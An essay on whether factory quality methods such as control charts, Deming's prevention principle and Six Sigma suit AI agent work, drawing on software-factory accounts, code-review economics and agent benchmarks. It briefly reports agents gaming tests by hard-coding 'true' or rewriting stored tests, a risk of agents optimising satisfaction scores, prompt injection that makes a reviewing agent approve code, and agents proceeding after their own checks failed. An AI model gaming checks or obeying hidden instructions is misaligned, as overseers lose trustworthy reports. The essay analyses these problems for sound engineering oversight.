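# Where manufacturing quality analogies break down for AI agent work

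## What factory quality methods assume

Quality control in manufacturing uses statistical and managerial methods to keep a stream of products close to a standard. Engineers in the American telephone industry developed the first of these methods in the 1920s. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on monitoring products by camera, describes statistical process control as still widely used nearly a hundred years later. A factory makes more than anyone can check carefully, so its managers need to judge from a limited number of measurements whether the work as a whole is good enough.

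Companies that give work to AI agents now have much the same problem. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a company can start far more runs in a day than its staff can read. An obvious idea is to manage runs the way a factory manages parts. Whether that works depends on what the factory methods assume.

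### What an agent's work looks like

A small company might give one agent whatever work comes up, even if the jobs have little in common except the model doing them. On Monday morning, someone asks it to fix a bug in the online shop. The agent reads the code, reproduces the fault, changes a few lines and runs the tests. The owner then wants a draft summary of a forty-page supplier contract before a call at noon. In the afternoon, the bookkeeper asks it to reconcile an account by matching each line of the bank statement to an entry in the books and explaining whatever doesn't match.

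Actual use is about as mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and found that nearly half were for software engineering. The rest were spread across customer service, sales, finance and other fields, none with more than a few percent. The jobs also vary in size. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted around 45 seconds, while in January 2026 about one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, a summary of research on OpenAI's Codex agent, reports that the share of users assigning a task that would take a person a full workday has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

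### How a factory controls quality

In a factory, a process is the set of causes (people, machines, materials, instructions) that repeatedly produces outputs. No process makes exactly the same thing twice. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, asked readers to write the letter *a* again and again and try to make every one alike. Nobody can, but each person's *a*'s stay within a certain range and are recognisably their own.

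Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, held that a process can vary and still be under control, as long as past experience allows a prediction, within limits, of how it will vary in the future. Many unknown causes together produce the routine variation, which a manager should leave alone. Other causes, such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of wire, are not part of this constant system. Shewhart called them assignable because an engineer can find and remove them.

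The control chart is the device for telling routine variation from a change in the process. An inspector takes a measurement at regular intervals and plots it. A centre line marks the average, and a limit on each side lies three standard deviations away (the standard deviation, written sigma, measures the ordinary spread of the results). For the share of items that are defective, meaning that they fail the standard by which inspectors judge them, the limits are

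p ± 3 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the average share defective and n the average number of items inspected each time. A point outside the limits sends somebody to look for a cause.

Shewhart applied this to a year of monthly figures for two kinds of apparatus. For the first, inspectors examined about 483 items a month and found 1.09 percent defective on average, which puts the upper limit at 2.5 percent. May, at 3.0 percent, and October, at 2.8 percent, exceeded it, and engineers later discovered at least some of the causes. The second kind also had a month at 3.0 percent, but chance alone could account for it. Its monthly samples averaged only about 149 items, so its upper limit was higher, at 3.3 percent.

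Shewhart set the limits at three standard deviations because experience, rather than mathematics, indicated that this was an acceptable economic balance between searching for faults that do not exist, which narrower limits encourage, and missing real ones, which wider limits allow. *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, puts the false-alarm rate at 0.27 percent, or about one point in 370, if the measurements follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The rate can be several times higher for counts of rare events. A process has also probably changed if the first 25 of 30 points fall above the centre line and the last five fall below it, even if no point crosses a limit.

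Shewhart reported early results for about thirty telephone items, made in lots running into the millions per year. As engineers removed assignable causes, the items went from 68 percent control in 1923–24 to 84 percent by late 1926, and the average share of defects fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in those years may explain part of the change.

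Whereas a control chart follows a process over time, acceptance sampling deals with a single lot. An inspector draws items from the lot at random, counts the defects, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces the practice to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, some might have failed in battle. The purpose is to decide about the lot, and NIST warns against reading the result as an estimate of the lot's quality. For example, if an inspector draws five items from a lot of fifty and accepts the lot if all five are good, a lot with five bad items will pass 58 percent of the time.

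Six Sigma is both a target and a method. According to IEEE's *Six Sigma*, the engineer Bill Smith introduced it at Motorola in 1987. The target is a process with so little variation that six standard deviations fit between its average and the nearest specification limit, and with no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. That figure allows the average to drift by one and a half standard deviations; a normally distributed process that never drifted would have far fewer defects. The method is a cycle of five steps: define the problem, measure, analyse the causes, improve, and control the result to keep the gain. Motorola also applied Six Sigma outside the factory. NIST's profile *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1988 Winner Motorola Inc* records that the target covered customer services and that employees logged defects in every function of the business.

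W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who became a teacher of managers, put the weight on prevention. The third of his fourteen points for management, as the Deming Institute lists them, is to stop depending on inspection and to build quality into the product in the first place. Built-in quality means changing how people and machines do the work so that the defect does not arise: a fixture that accepts a part only the right way round, for instance, in place of an inspector who looks for parts put in backwards. Deming's tenth point rejects slogans that demand zero defects from workers, on the ground that most causes of poor quality lie in the system and beyond the workers' power. (Motorola's stated goal in 1988 was "Zero defects in everything we do.")

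Deming wanted to keep some inspection, and had a rule based on costs for when it pays. Factories still inspect too. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, observes that nobody argues against built-in quality any more, yet car makers still test every engine. Prevention misses some defects, and one that then passes every check and reaches the customer is called an escape.

### Sixty clean outputs

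Suppose the small company's agent finished 1,000 tasks last month. The owner carefully checks a random sample of 60 outputs and finds no defects. What can the owner conclude about all 1,000?

Suppose the true defect rate were 5 percent. Each output drawn would then have a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the chance that all 60 were sound would be

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

which is under 5 percent. Any higher defect rate would make a clean sample rarer still. So either the rate is below about 5 percent, or the owner has had the sort of luck that comes less than one time in twenty. In the usual phrase, the defect rate is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

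Medical researchers use a shortcut for the same calculation, called the "rule of three". If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a given harm, the upper limit on the rate of that harm is 3/n, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. For 60 patients, that is 3/60, or 5 percent. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. A defect rate of 5 percent would mean 50 bad outputs in the month, and a clean sample of 60 cannot rule out 40 bad ones. To support Six Sigma's 3.4 defects per million in the same way, the owner would need to check about 880,000 outputs and find no defects. The result also depends on how carefully the owner checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and an owner who skims 60 contract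 summaries will likewise miss most of the errors in them.

### The five assumptions

The arithmetic itself is not in dispute. To run a business on it, though, the owner needs five further things to be true.

1. The outputs form one stable population of similar items. Shewhart's manufacturer turns out "millions of the same kind of thing every year." The owner's sample might hold 50 bug fixes, six contract summaries and four reconciliations. It still puts a ceiling on the average defect rate across the mix, but four clean reconciliations, taken alone, are compatible with a defect rate of 50 percent. An agent's tasks can differ so much in kind and difficulty that the average describes none of them.

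2. Defects are independent of one another. Multiplying 0.95 by itself sixty times is legitimate only if one sound output gives no information about the next. Drawing at random from the whole month secures this for that month's outputs; taking all sixty from one quiet week does not. Since one model, and often one set of instructions, is behind every run, a misreading that spoils one output may spoil every similar one.

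3. A defect has a typical cost. Fifty spoiled bars of soap cost about fifty times as much as one, so a soap maker can convert a defect rate into money and decide how much checking is worth. With an agent, a clumsy sentence in a summary and a payment to the wrong account each count as one defect. Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample as irreversible, and still cautioned that a single error among the riskier ones could have significant consequences.

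4. The standard exists before the work does. An inspector with a gauge knows the permitted diameter before the part arrives, whereas a request to an agent often leaves part of the standard unstated. When Claude Code stopped without an interruption from the user, Anthropic found, the reason in 13 percent of cases was to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

5. The future process will resemble the past one. Shewhart thought people would readily bet on the share of heads in a hundred tosses of a penny thirty years ahead, and would not bet on the price of a stock. Sampling last month's work is useful for next month only if the process is more like the penny. An agent's process can change overnight, because the model behind it can. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, describe a free data-extraction tool that they launched on one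 OpenAI model and evaluated on a newer one after changing a single input in the code. They expect to keep switching as OpenAI retires old models. A factory that replaces a machine can requalify the process, that is, test it afresh before trusting its output again.

### Factories break the assumptions too

No factory satisfies all five perfectly. Factory defects are not always independent, since one contaminated delivery can ruin a thousand parts. A short production run may end before the control chart has enough points to be useful. A custom workshop may never make the same piece twice, and its customers change the drawings partway through. Shewhart wrote that in the majority of cases a product's quality varied from causes outside any constant system, and the items that showed only 68 percent control were made in very large numbers. Control charts exist because processes are so often unstable.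 A factory needs only the weaker assumption that its engineers can find and remove disturbances until the process is stable.

Some agent work closely resembles factory work. Megahed and colleagues treat extracting data from documents as a measurement system, and recommend AI for it when there are many records, the fields can be defined in advance, and someone can check a sample against the originals. In a test on thirty vehicle recall notices, each processed by two models, four reviewers gave 720 ratings to individual fields, and 98.6 percent of the ratings were "fully correct". One-off projects are at the other extreme. *Improve Software Quality by Reusing Knowledge and Experience*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article from the 1990s, argued that factory-style statistical control is impossible for software, because manufacturers learn from massive repetition and a team develops a program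 only once.

"Impossible" seems too strong for an agent that fixes bugs every day, since some of that work repeats. The small company's requests fall at different points along this range. Reconciling the same account every month is close to a repeated process, and the bookkeeper could write down most of the standard beforehand. The standard for the contract summary is looser and depends on what the owner plans to do on the noon call. Each bug is new, but several hundred fixes by one agent in one code base may have enough in common to measure.

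## The case for running agent work like a factory

Programmers have talked about software factories for more than half a century. Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) traces the term to "The economics of program production", a paper Bob Bemer gave in 1968. The hope was to produce software by a repeatable, measurable process, much as car makers produce parts. This mostly failed, and Osmani thinks that is partly because ideas are harder to mass-produce than car parts.

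Coding agents have revived the hope. Osmani, a software engineer, describes the factory in three layers. A loop is one agent doing one job by gathering information, acting and checking the result, then repeating these steps until some condition is met. A harness is everything around the loop, such as the isolated computer it runs on, its tools, its memory, and the checks that decide when the job is done. A factory is many loops running at once, which take work from a queue and send the results to a review gate.

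In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for how far a team has gone in this direction, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The developer Simon Willison summarised it in *The Five Levels* (2026). There are really six, because Shapiro counts from zero:

- Level 0, "spicy autocomplete": the programmer accepts suggestions or pastes in snippets from a chatbot.
- Level 1, the coding intern: the AI writes unimportant pieces, and a person reviews all of them.
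- Level 2, the junior developer: programmer and AI work as a pair, and the programmer still reads every line.
- Level 3, the developer: the AI writes most of the code, and the programmer becomes a full-time reviewer.
- Level 4, the engineering team: the person works on plans and specifications, and agents do the rest.
- Level 5, the dark software factory: specifications go in, software comes out, and nobody looks at the code.

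The term "dark" comes from robot factories that run with the lights off. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has operated some since 2001, according to Osmani. Shapiro knew only a handful of people at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five. Reaching level 5 means giving up inspection by people, and the case for doing that relies heavily on Deming.

### Making the review comment unnecessary

In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, offers the title as a rule of thumb. In his example, a simple bug fix takes half an hour to write, and getting a colleague to review it takes about five hours, most of it waiting. The fix takes a week if architects must first approve a design, and a quarter of a year if another team has to schedule it. An agent that writes the fix in three minutes saves 27 minutes, but the review still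 takes about five hours. Pennarun admits that he knows of no theory behind the factor of ten, and his only evidence for it is his own experience.

Pennarun's more serious charge is that review hides the causes of defects. He asks readers to imagine a factory with two rounds of inspection. The first inspectors relax because the second will catch what they miss. The second are reluctant to make their colleagues look bad. The people making the product leave the checking to both. The calculation that each round removes most of the remaining defects leaves out these incentives. Toyota instead gave its workers a button to stop the line when they saw a defect. Pennarun says American car makers installed the same buttons, but nobody pressed them because workers were afraid of getting fired.

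Pennarun argues that "the coder did it wrong" is always a symptom, and that the useful question is why the coder was able to get it wrong. The reviewer's job is then to find a change that makes a whole class of review comments unnecessary. Pennarun's example is the automatic formatter for the Go programming language, which ended review comments about white space.

The small company could work this way too. Suppose its agent summarises a supplier contract and leaves out the date on which the contract renews automatically. An owner who relies on inspection would just add the date, but one who follows Pennarun would change the standing instructions so that every summary must quote the renewal clause or state that there is none. That owner would also add an automatic check that rejects any summary without that line. The same omission would then be much less likely, even though the next contract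 will be a different document.

Pennarun warns that cutting review stages without replacing them leads to products like the Ford Pinto, an American car notorious for catching fire. He advises starting with small components from small teams that trust one another, so that whoever assembles the components can check less. He overstates the precedent when he writes that Toyota eliminated the inspection phase entirely, since car makers still test every engine, as Baudin pointed out. But his argument depends only on inspection shrinking as prevention improves.

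### StrongDM's factory

The best-known attempt at level 5 comes from StrongDM, a company whose software controls who may use a business's servers and data. In July 2025 it set up an AI team of three. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by the team's chief (McCarthy, 2026), states that people must not write or review code. It adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text) has room to improve.

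People at StrongDM write specifications and scenarios. Agents write the code, run it, and keep revising until it performs well enough. The team designed the rest of the process in response to problems it ran into. The agents did not get very far until they had tests, and then they took shortcuts. An agent can satisfy a narrow test with a line that always returns "true", and it can rewrite any test stored alongside the code.

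The team's answer was to use scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from beginning to end. They are often kept outside the code base, where the agents writing the program cannot fit their work to them. McCarthy compares this with the holdout set in machine learning, the examples researchers keep out of training to test a model on material it has not seen. A language model judges what happens when the software runs through a scenario.

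Since much of the software itself contains agents, the same scenario can go well once and badly the next time. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed, over all scenarios

If a team runs 200 scenarios ten times each and 1,900 of the 2,000 runs look satisfactory, the score is 95 percent. The other 5 percent corresponds to the share defective on Shewhart's chart, except that a model judges the runs instead of a gauge, and the team chooses the scenarios, whereas a factory inspector samples at random from actual production. The score predicts customers' experience only as far as the scenarios resemble what customers do.

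Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes how the team built working imitations of the outside services that its product connects to, including Okta, Jira, Slack and Google Docs. The team gave agents each service's public documentation and had them build a program that responds in the same way. It tested each imitation with the popular libraries developers already use to connect to the real service, aiming for complete compatibility. The imitations let StrongDM run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits, and rehearse failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

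Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team formed, and saw working clones of half a dozen services, with many simulated users running through scenarios. StrongDM has also released a program of about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversation histories. So three people can quickly build a good deal of software this way. The quality of that software is unknown, since McCarthy reports no satisfaction score, defect rate or escape rate, and no comparison with a similar product whose programmers read the code.

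StrongDM's sale does not settle the matter either. On 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy's essay appeared, the security company Delinea (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, reported that the sale closed on 5 March. Delinea presented the purchase as a way to combine the two companies' access controls, so outsiders can learn little about the factory from it.

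Other companies have since built their own. *How we built a software factory that builds itself* (Webster, 2026) describes one at CircleCI, which makes software-testing tools. It turns a request into a change that is ready to merge into the main code. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes another that reproduces reported bugs, writes tested fixes and reviews changes, working for hours at a time without help. Its makers use it for much of their daily engineering. Both accounts come from the people who built the factories.

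### Objections to the dark factory

Willison was impressed, but asked how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. Hidden scenarios partly answer this, and Willison likens them to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective in traditional software. He was also surprised that the software built from unreviewed code was security software. The method interests him far less if it costs $1,000 a day for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month.

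Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* questions how well agents can prove that agent-written code works. Testing by a second person is useful because that person's assumptions differ from the programmer's, and this difference shrinks when the same kind of model writes and judges the code. The article also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for satisfaction scores may learn to score well without satisfying anyone. No industry standard defines a high enough score for customers, and nobody knows who is liable when code that no human has read fails.

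Hiding the scenarios partly addresses the Goodhart problem, since it is harder for an agent to optimize for scenarios it can't see. It does less about shared blind spots, because a model that misunderstands what users want can make the same mistake when it writes the code and when it judges the result. StrongDM could reduce that risk by using judges from a different AI company, and could measure it by having people rate a sample of the same runs. Publishing how often people and the judges agree would do more for the factory's credibility than another demonstration.

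Osmani worries about a problem that takes longer to appear. He calls it comprehension debt, the widening gap between the amount of code that exists and the amount any person still understands. He cites Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, who ran a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. This is one practitioner's experience, reported second-hand, but it shows how a team's code can pass its tests every day while the team loses the ability to repair its product.

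Osmani would let a loop run unattended if the check on its work is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. One of Horthy's loops fixes a single kind of untidy code each night and proposes a change short enough to read over breakfast. People still review changes to billing and login systems. By August Osmani had moved nearer to the factory view. In *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), he locates quality in the constraints around an agent, including tests, security scans and limits on what it may change, and would call people in only when those automatic guardrails break. He states the position he has settled on in the headline of his September article, *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (2026).

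### The economics of mandatory review

In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours reviewing code, and a change often waits more than a day for a first response. Review was also never as useful as people assumed. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviewers rarely find deep logical bugs and mostly comment on style and maintainability.

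Having agents write and people review, the arrangement most companies reach first, looks to him like a dead end. Agents produce more code than people can read, so the queue grows. The code is also plausible and the tests pass, so tired reviewers wave it through. In effect he is asking whether

chance that a person catches a defect the agents missed × cost of that defect

is greater than the cost of the review. As reviewing agents improve, the chance falls, while an hour of a developer's time costs the same as before. Deming's own rule for when to inspect rested on a similar comparison of costs. Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. Everywhere else a structured report from reviewing agents would be enough, and managers would track the share of defects that escape.

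The paper contains no experiment. The first task Monperrus lists for future research is a controlled comparison of how well agents and people find defects. Without that comparison, nobody can fill in the first term of his calculation. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions in code to make a reviewing agent approve it, and that no complete defence exists.

Some of the missing evidence has since become available. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed, and traced each to the change that introduced it. They then gave that change to a reviewing agent without saying that it contained a bug. On open-source projects, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, was 47.7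 percent.

The average combines two groups of bugs that matter differently for Monperrus's argument. The best agent caught 64.2 percent of the bugs that the original review had missed and people discovered only after the change was merged, which supports his case. It also caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught in time, so a team relying on it alone would have missed about a fifth of them. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

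Yang and colleagues conclude that people are still needed, and advise teams to match the amount of review to the complexity of the change. This is close to the exception Monperrus makes for risky work. But detection is rising so fast that a line drawn between routine and risky changes in February would have been in the wrong place by July, and it will probably keep moving.

### Statistical control for language models

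StrongDM and Monperrus borrow the factory's principles, and several research groups have also borrowed its instruments, including the control chart. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that asked one another questions from a set of fifty, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. At each step the researchers reduced the agents' responses to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. When they fixed the chart's limits using an early stretch of the simulation, it gave repeated alarms even though nothing had gone wrong, because the agents were learning the new answers. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, the chart mostly accommodated the learning.

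A chart can therefore track agents if its baseline moves with them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general method: choose a score connected to validity, safety or performance, estimate how it normally behaves, and apply a rule that detects lasting departures. The choice of score matters because some scores, like the one Helm and colleagues plotted, show that agents' answers have changed but not whether they are better or worse.

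Six Sigma has an imitator too. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the agent company Lyzr, split a job into small steps, have several models attempt each step, and take the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong 5 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five attempts are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

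or about 1,200 per million. By going up to thirteen attempts when the first five disagree, they report reaching the Six Sigma standard of 3.4 defects per million on invoices, support tickets and contracts.

The headline figure assumes that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors at about 0.08 when the models come from different families, and they derive an upper bound on the error rate for correlated attempts. Putting 0.08 into that bound gives about 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. The true rate could be much lower, but it is no longer guaranteed to meet Six Sigma. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

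Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, make the same point in a survey of what they call statistical control: taking more samples reduces random error and leaves shared, systematic error where it was. By control they mean steering a single run, which is a different thing from charting many. At each step a controller decides whether to continue, check, try another branch, go back or give up. In simplified form, their model of how mistakes develop over a run is

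next error = k × present error + new error

Early mistakes fade when k is below one and grow when it is above one. McCarthy's observation that from late 2024 long coding runs "began to compound correctness rather than error" would mean that k had fallen below one. Cai and colleagues offer the equation as an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured k for StrongDM. The equation still shows why a factory would put checks inside a run as well as at the end, because a check at step three reduces the new error before the remaining steps can multiply it.

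Researchers have also had agents carry out the five-step Six Sigma cycle. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) assigns the steps to specialised agents that look for anomalies in industrial data. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow the cycle's rules. Each step has prerequisites, so an engineer who finds that the gauge is unreliable must not go on to analyse the measurements. The researchers built 97 tasks from 15 industrial cases and made matched versions in which the same check sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

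Across 13 models, agents took the right route 92 percent of the time when they should have gone ahead, but 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. They often had the evidence they needed, and in 174 of the errors, the agent had correctly computed the failing check before it ran the analysis that the check ruled out. The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at these points in 47 percent of them.

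The experiment tested agents doing quality work for factories, so it doesn't directly show whether factory methods improve agents. Its results do give a reason not to hand the whole improvement cycle to the agents whose work needs improving, and they show how much the system around an agent matters. Telling the agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the job raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the "stop" decisions from 23 to 79 percent, but lowered its score on the "go" decisions from 82 to 67 percent. In a smaller follow-up, a plain statement of the rules improved one DeepSeek model's score on "stop" decisions by 25 points with almost no loss on "go" decisions, but made Astra much worse at going ahead. A manager who changed the instructions without measuring both kinds of decision could easily conclude that an agent had improved when it had only become more reluctant to go ahead.

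### What Deming's method requires

Unlike a factory, an agent doesn't make the same thing over and over. The strongest reply to this objection is that Deming's method concerns the system that produces the work and never required identical products. His tenth point attributes most causes of poor quality to the system, and Motorola extended its quality programme to customer service, where no two calls are alike.

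On this view, only the causes of defects have to repeat. The small company's bug fixes, contract summaries and reconciliations have little in common as products, but they share a model, a set of standing instructions, the same tools and the same automatic checks. Suppose the tool that opens documents silently drops everything after page thirty. The agent will miss a termination clause at the back of a contract, and will report payments as missing when it reconciles a long bank statement. Anyone who asks Pennarun's question about either of these seemingly unrelated defects will find the tool, and repairing it once improves both kinds of work. This doesn't require a defect rate, or even a definition of a typical task.

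*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, applies the argument to AI safety. It contends that tests and output filters catch failures after the model has produced them, so developers should change the conditions inside the model that give rise to failures. Its author is promoting a product that is supposed to do this. A reader replied that mature industries such as aviation combine sound design with monitoring and later checks. The reply seems right, and it is closer than the post to what Deming recommended.

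On this reading, the factory view has weaker requirements than the sixty-output calculation, but two remain. First, causes must recur often enough to be worth removing. A rule about renewal clauses helps with every contract, whereas a misreading caused by one oddly worded email may leave nothing to fix. Second, the owner must be able to tell whether a change helped. That is easy after the repair to the document tool, because anyone can open a long file and look. After a change to the standing instructions, the owner usually has to compare many runs from before and after, so the tasks must again be similar enough for that.

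## The case that agent work needs a different model

Two groups of critics doubt that factory methods, including Deming's, help much in managing knowledge work. The first group, from product development and software engineering, argues that knowledge work is design, whereas factories copy existing designs. The second would borrow from safety engineering and insurance, which deal with failures too rare and too severe for a defect rate to be much help. Most of the first group wrote about human teams, years before AI agents existed, so not all of their reasons apply to agents.

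### Designing and copying

A car factory builds the same model thousands of times, but engineers design that model only once, and a second identical design would be worthless. The Open Group's *Lean Product Development* attributes much of the disagreement over factory methods to people confusing repetitive production with the non-repetitive work of design.

Copying software is trivial. Raczynski wrote *Is Statistical Process Control Applicable to Software Development Processes?* after his employer set out to climb a widely used rating scheme for software organisations, whose top two levels required statistical process control. He noticed that a software company's production line copies ones and zeros, and that for practical purposes every copy is perfect, so a control chart is of no use there. That leaves only the engineering to chart, and manufacturers had not traditionally used control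 charts on their own engineering.

Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012), by Stefan Thomke and Donald Reinertsen, explains how product development differs from manufacturing. Factory tasks are repetitive and fairly predictable, and a physical object can be in only one place at a time. In development, many tasks are unique, the requirements keep changing, and the output is information. In more than fifty combined years of studying and advising companies, Thomke and Reinertsen had never seen a development project whose requirements stayed stable throughout. Customers struggle to specify something that doesn't exist yet, and engineers change their preferences as they test alternatives. A departure from the plan that would be a fault on a production line may therefore be a discovery in development.

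Varied work also changes how queues behave. In a repetitive process, 5 percent more work takes about 5 percent more time. In a highly variable one, Thomke and Reinertsen warn, it may take 100 percent more. The simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random job lengths, shows why. If u is the share of time a worker is busy, then

average number of jobs waiting or in progress = u / (1 − u)

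A worker who is busy 90 percent of the time has an average of nine jobs on hand. With 5 percent more work, the average rises to about seventeen. A company can always start more agents, but work piles up in the same way for the person who reviews their output. This backlog is easy to miss because unread files take up no floor space.

### When variability is worth having

Thomke and Reinertsen disagree most sharply with the quality movement over its demand to "get it right the first time". They argue that this demand pushes teams towards the least risky solution, even when it offers an improvement customers would hardly notice.

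*Embracing Variability* (Reinertsen, 2012) gives the economic reasoning. The expected value of an attempt is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its value. Quality programmes concentrate on the probabilities. Reinertsen wants managers to look at the payoffs as well, because whether variability is good or bad depends on what the good and bad results are worth.

Suppose the small company wants more of its online shoppers to complete their purchases. Its agent can make a safe change to the checkout page that is certain to bring in $100, or it can rebuild the page, which has a one-in-four chance of bringing in $1,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. The owner tries the new page on a test copy first and, if it fails, spends $20 worth of time recognising the failure and deleting it.

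safe change: $100
rebuild: 0.25 × $1,000 − 0.75 × $20 = $235

The rebuild fails three times out of four but is still the better choice. A manager who judged the agent by its defect rate would forbid the rebuild. But if failures reached the live shop and each cost $300 in lost orders, the rebuild would be worth only $25. The two choices are worth the same when each failure costs $200.

Reinertsen uses the example of a financial option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The option costs 2 and the fixed price is 50, which is also the average of the possible market prices. If those prices have a standard deviation of 5, the buyer roughly breaks even on average. If it is 15, the buyer gains about 4 on average, because the profit grows with the market price while the loss can't exceed the 2 paid for the option.

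Plenty of agent work has the opposite payoff. A brilliant summary of a supplier contract is worth little more than an adequate one, but a summary that omits the termination clause can be very expensive. Variability only does harm in this kind of work, which also includes bookkeeping. Reinertsen's argument applies where an excellent result is worth far more than a decent one and somebody can spot the failures with little effort.

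Managers can sometimes create those conditions by getting feedback sooner. Reinertsen imagines a lottery that pays $3,000 for the right three-digit number. Buying all three digits at once costs $3, which is exactly what the ticket is worth on average. A player who pays $1 per digit, and learns whether each is right before buying the next, usually stops after the first. The average outlay is then

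$1 + 0.1 × $1 + 0.01 × $1 = $1.11

which is 63 percent less for the same chance of winning. The owner of the shop does something similar by asking the agent for a sketch of the new checkout page before it writes any code.

Thomke and Reinertsen support their case with a study of 391 teams that designed custom computer chips. Teams that ran early, frequent tests made more errors, but they could build prototypes cheaply and needed less time and effort overall than teams that tried to get the design right the first time. Because the second group also faced higher prototyping costs, the study supports failing early when prototypes are cheap but doesn't show what to do when they are expensive. With agents, a second attempt takes little effort, but finding out whether the first one failed can take much more.

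Reinertsen also disagrees with Deming about when to intervene. Deming showed that adjusting a machine after every random miss doubles the variance of its output, because each result then contains its own random error plus the correction for the previous one. Reinertsen says this is right when each result is independent of the last, but in development each step starts from wherever the previous step ended. He illustrates this with a running total of 1,000 coin tosses, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. The total crossed zero 38 times in the first 500 tosses and never in the second 500. The drift was random, but waiting for it to reverse would have been a poor plan.

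A long agent run can drift in the same way, because a misreading at step two becomes the starting point for step three. (The coin tosses are the case k = 1 in the equation Cai and colleagues use for errors within a run.) Shewhart's advice to leave routine variation alone may suit a series of separate runs, but within a single run someone or something has to correct the drift, whatever caused it.

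### Why factory data transfer badly

Long before AI agents, software engineers argued about whether manufacturing quality models suited their work. In *Can a manufacturing quality model work for software?*, Binder (1997) concluded that the Six Sigma approach to hardware quality "simply does not work" for software. Raczynski's objections are mostly about the data.

One argument is that a control chart detects problems less reliably when it mixes different kinds of work. If a machine that cuts iron screws starts receiving brass as well, the results spread out, the limits widen, and the chart becomes less likely to reveal a worn part. A factory can fix this by keeping a separate chart for each material, but a software team would need so many charts that each would have too few points to be useful.

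A count of defects also means nothing without something to divide it by. Raczynski compares two suppliers of cable. One delivered 100,000 feet with 20 defects and the other 10,000 feet with 10, so the first supplier's cable has a fifth as many defects per foot. Code has no equivalent of the foot, because two programs of the same length can offer very different opportunities for error. The problem is at least as bad for a contract summary. If the contract has 200 clauses and the agent leaves out one that matters, the company can record one defective summary out of one, which is a million defects per million, or one omission in 200 opportunities, which is 5,000 per million. A Six Sigma target is hard to take seriously when the result depends that much on the choice of unit.

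Raczynski also points out that code reviewers sleep badly, get divorced and resent their managers, and that nobody can remove these causes the way they would replace a worn roller. This objection is much weaker for agents, because a developer can start the same agent on the same task fifty times from the same files and instructions. A human team would remember its previous attempts.

Victor Basili and Gianluigi Caldiera raised the lack of repetition as an objection in *Improve Software Quality by Reusing Knowledge and Experience*. Basili's *The Experience Factory*, a paper from a NASA report, explains that a team that rarely makes the same thing twice has to learn from one process about another, so its models are bound to be less rigorous and more abstract.

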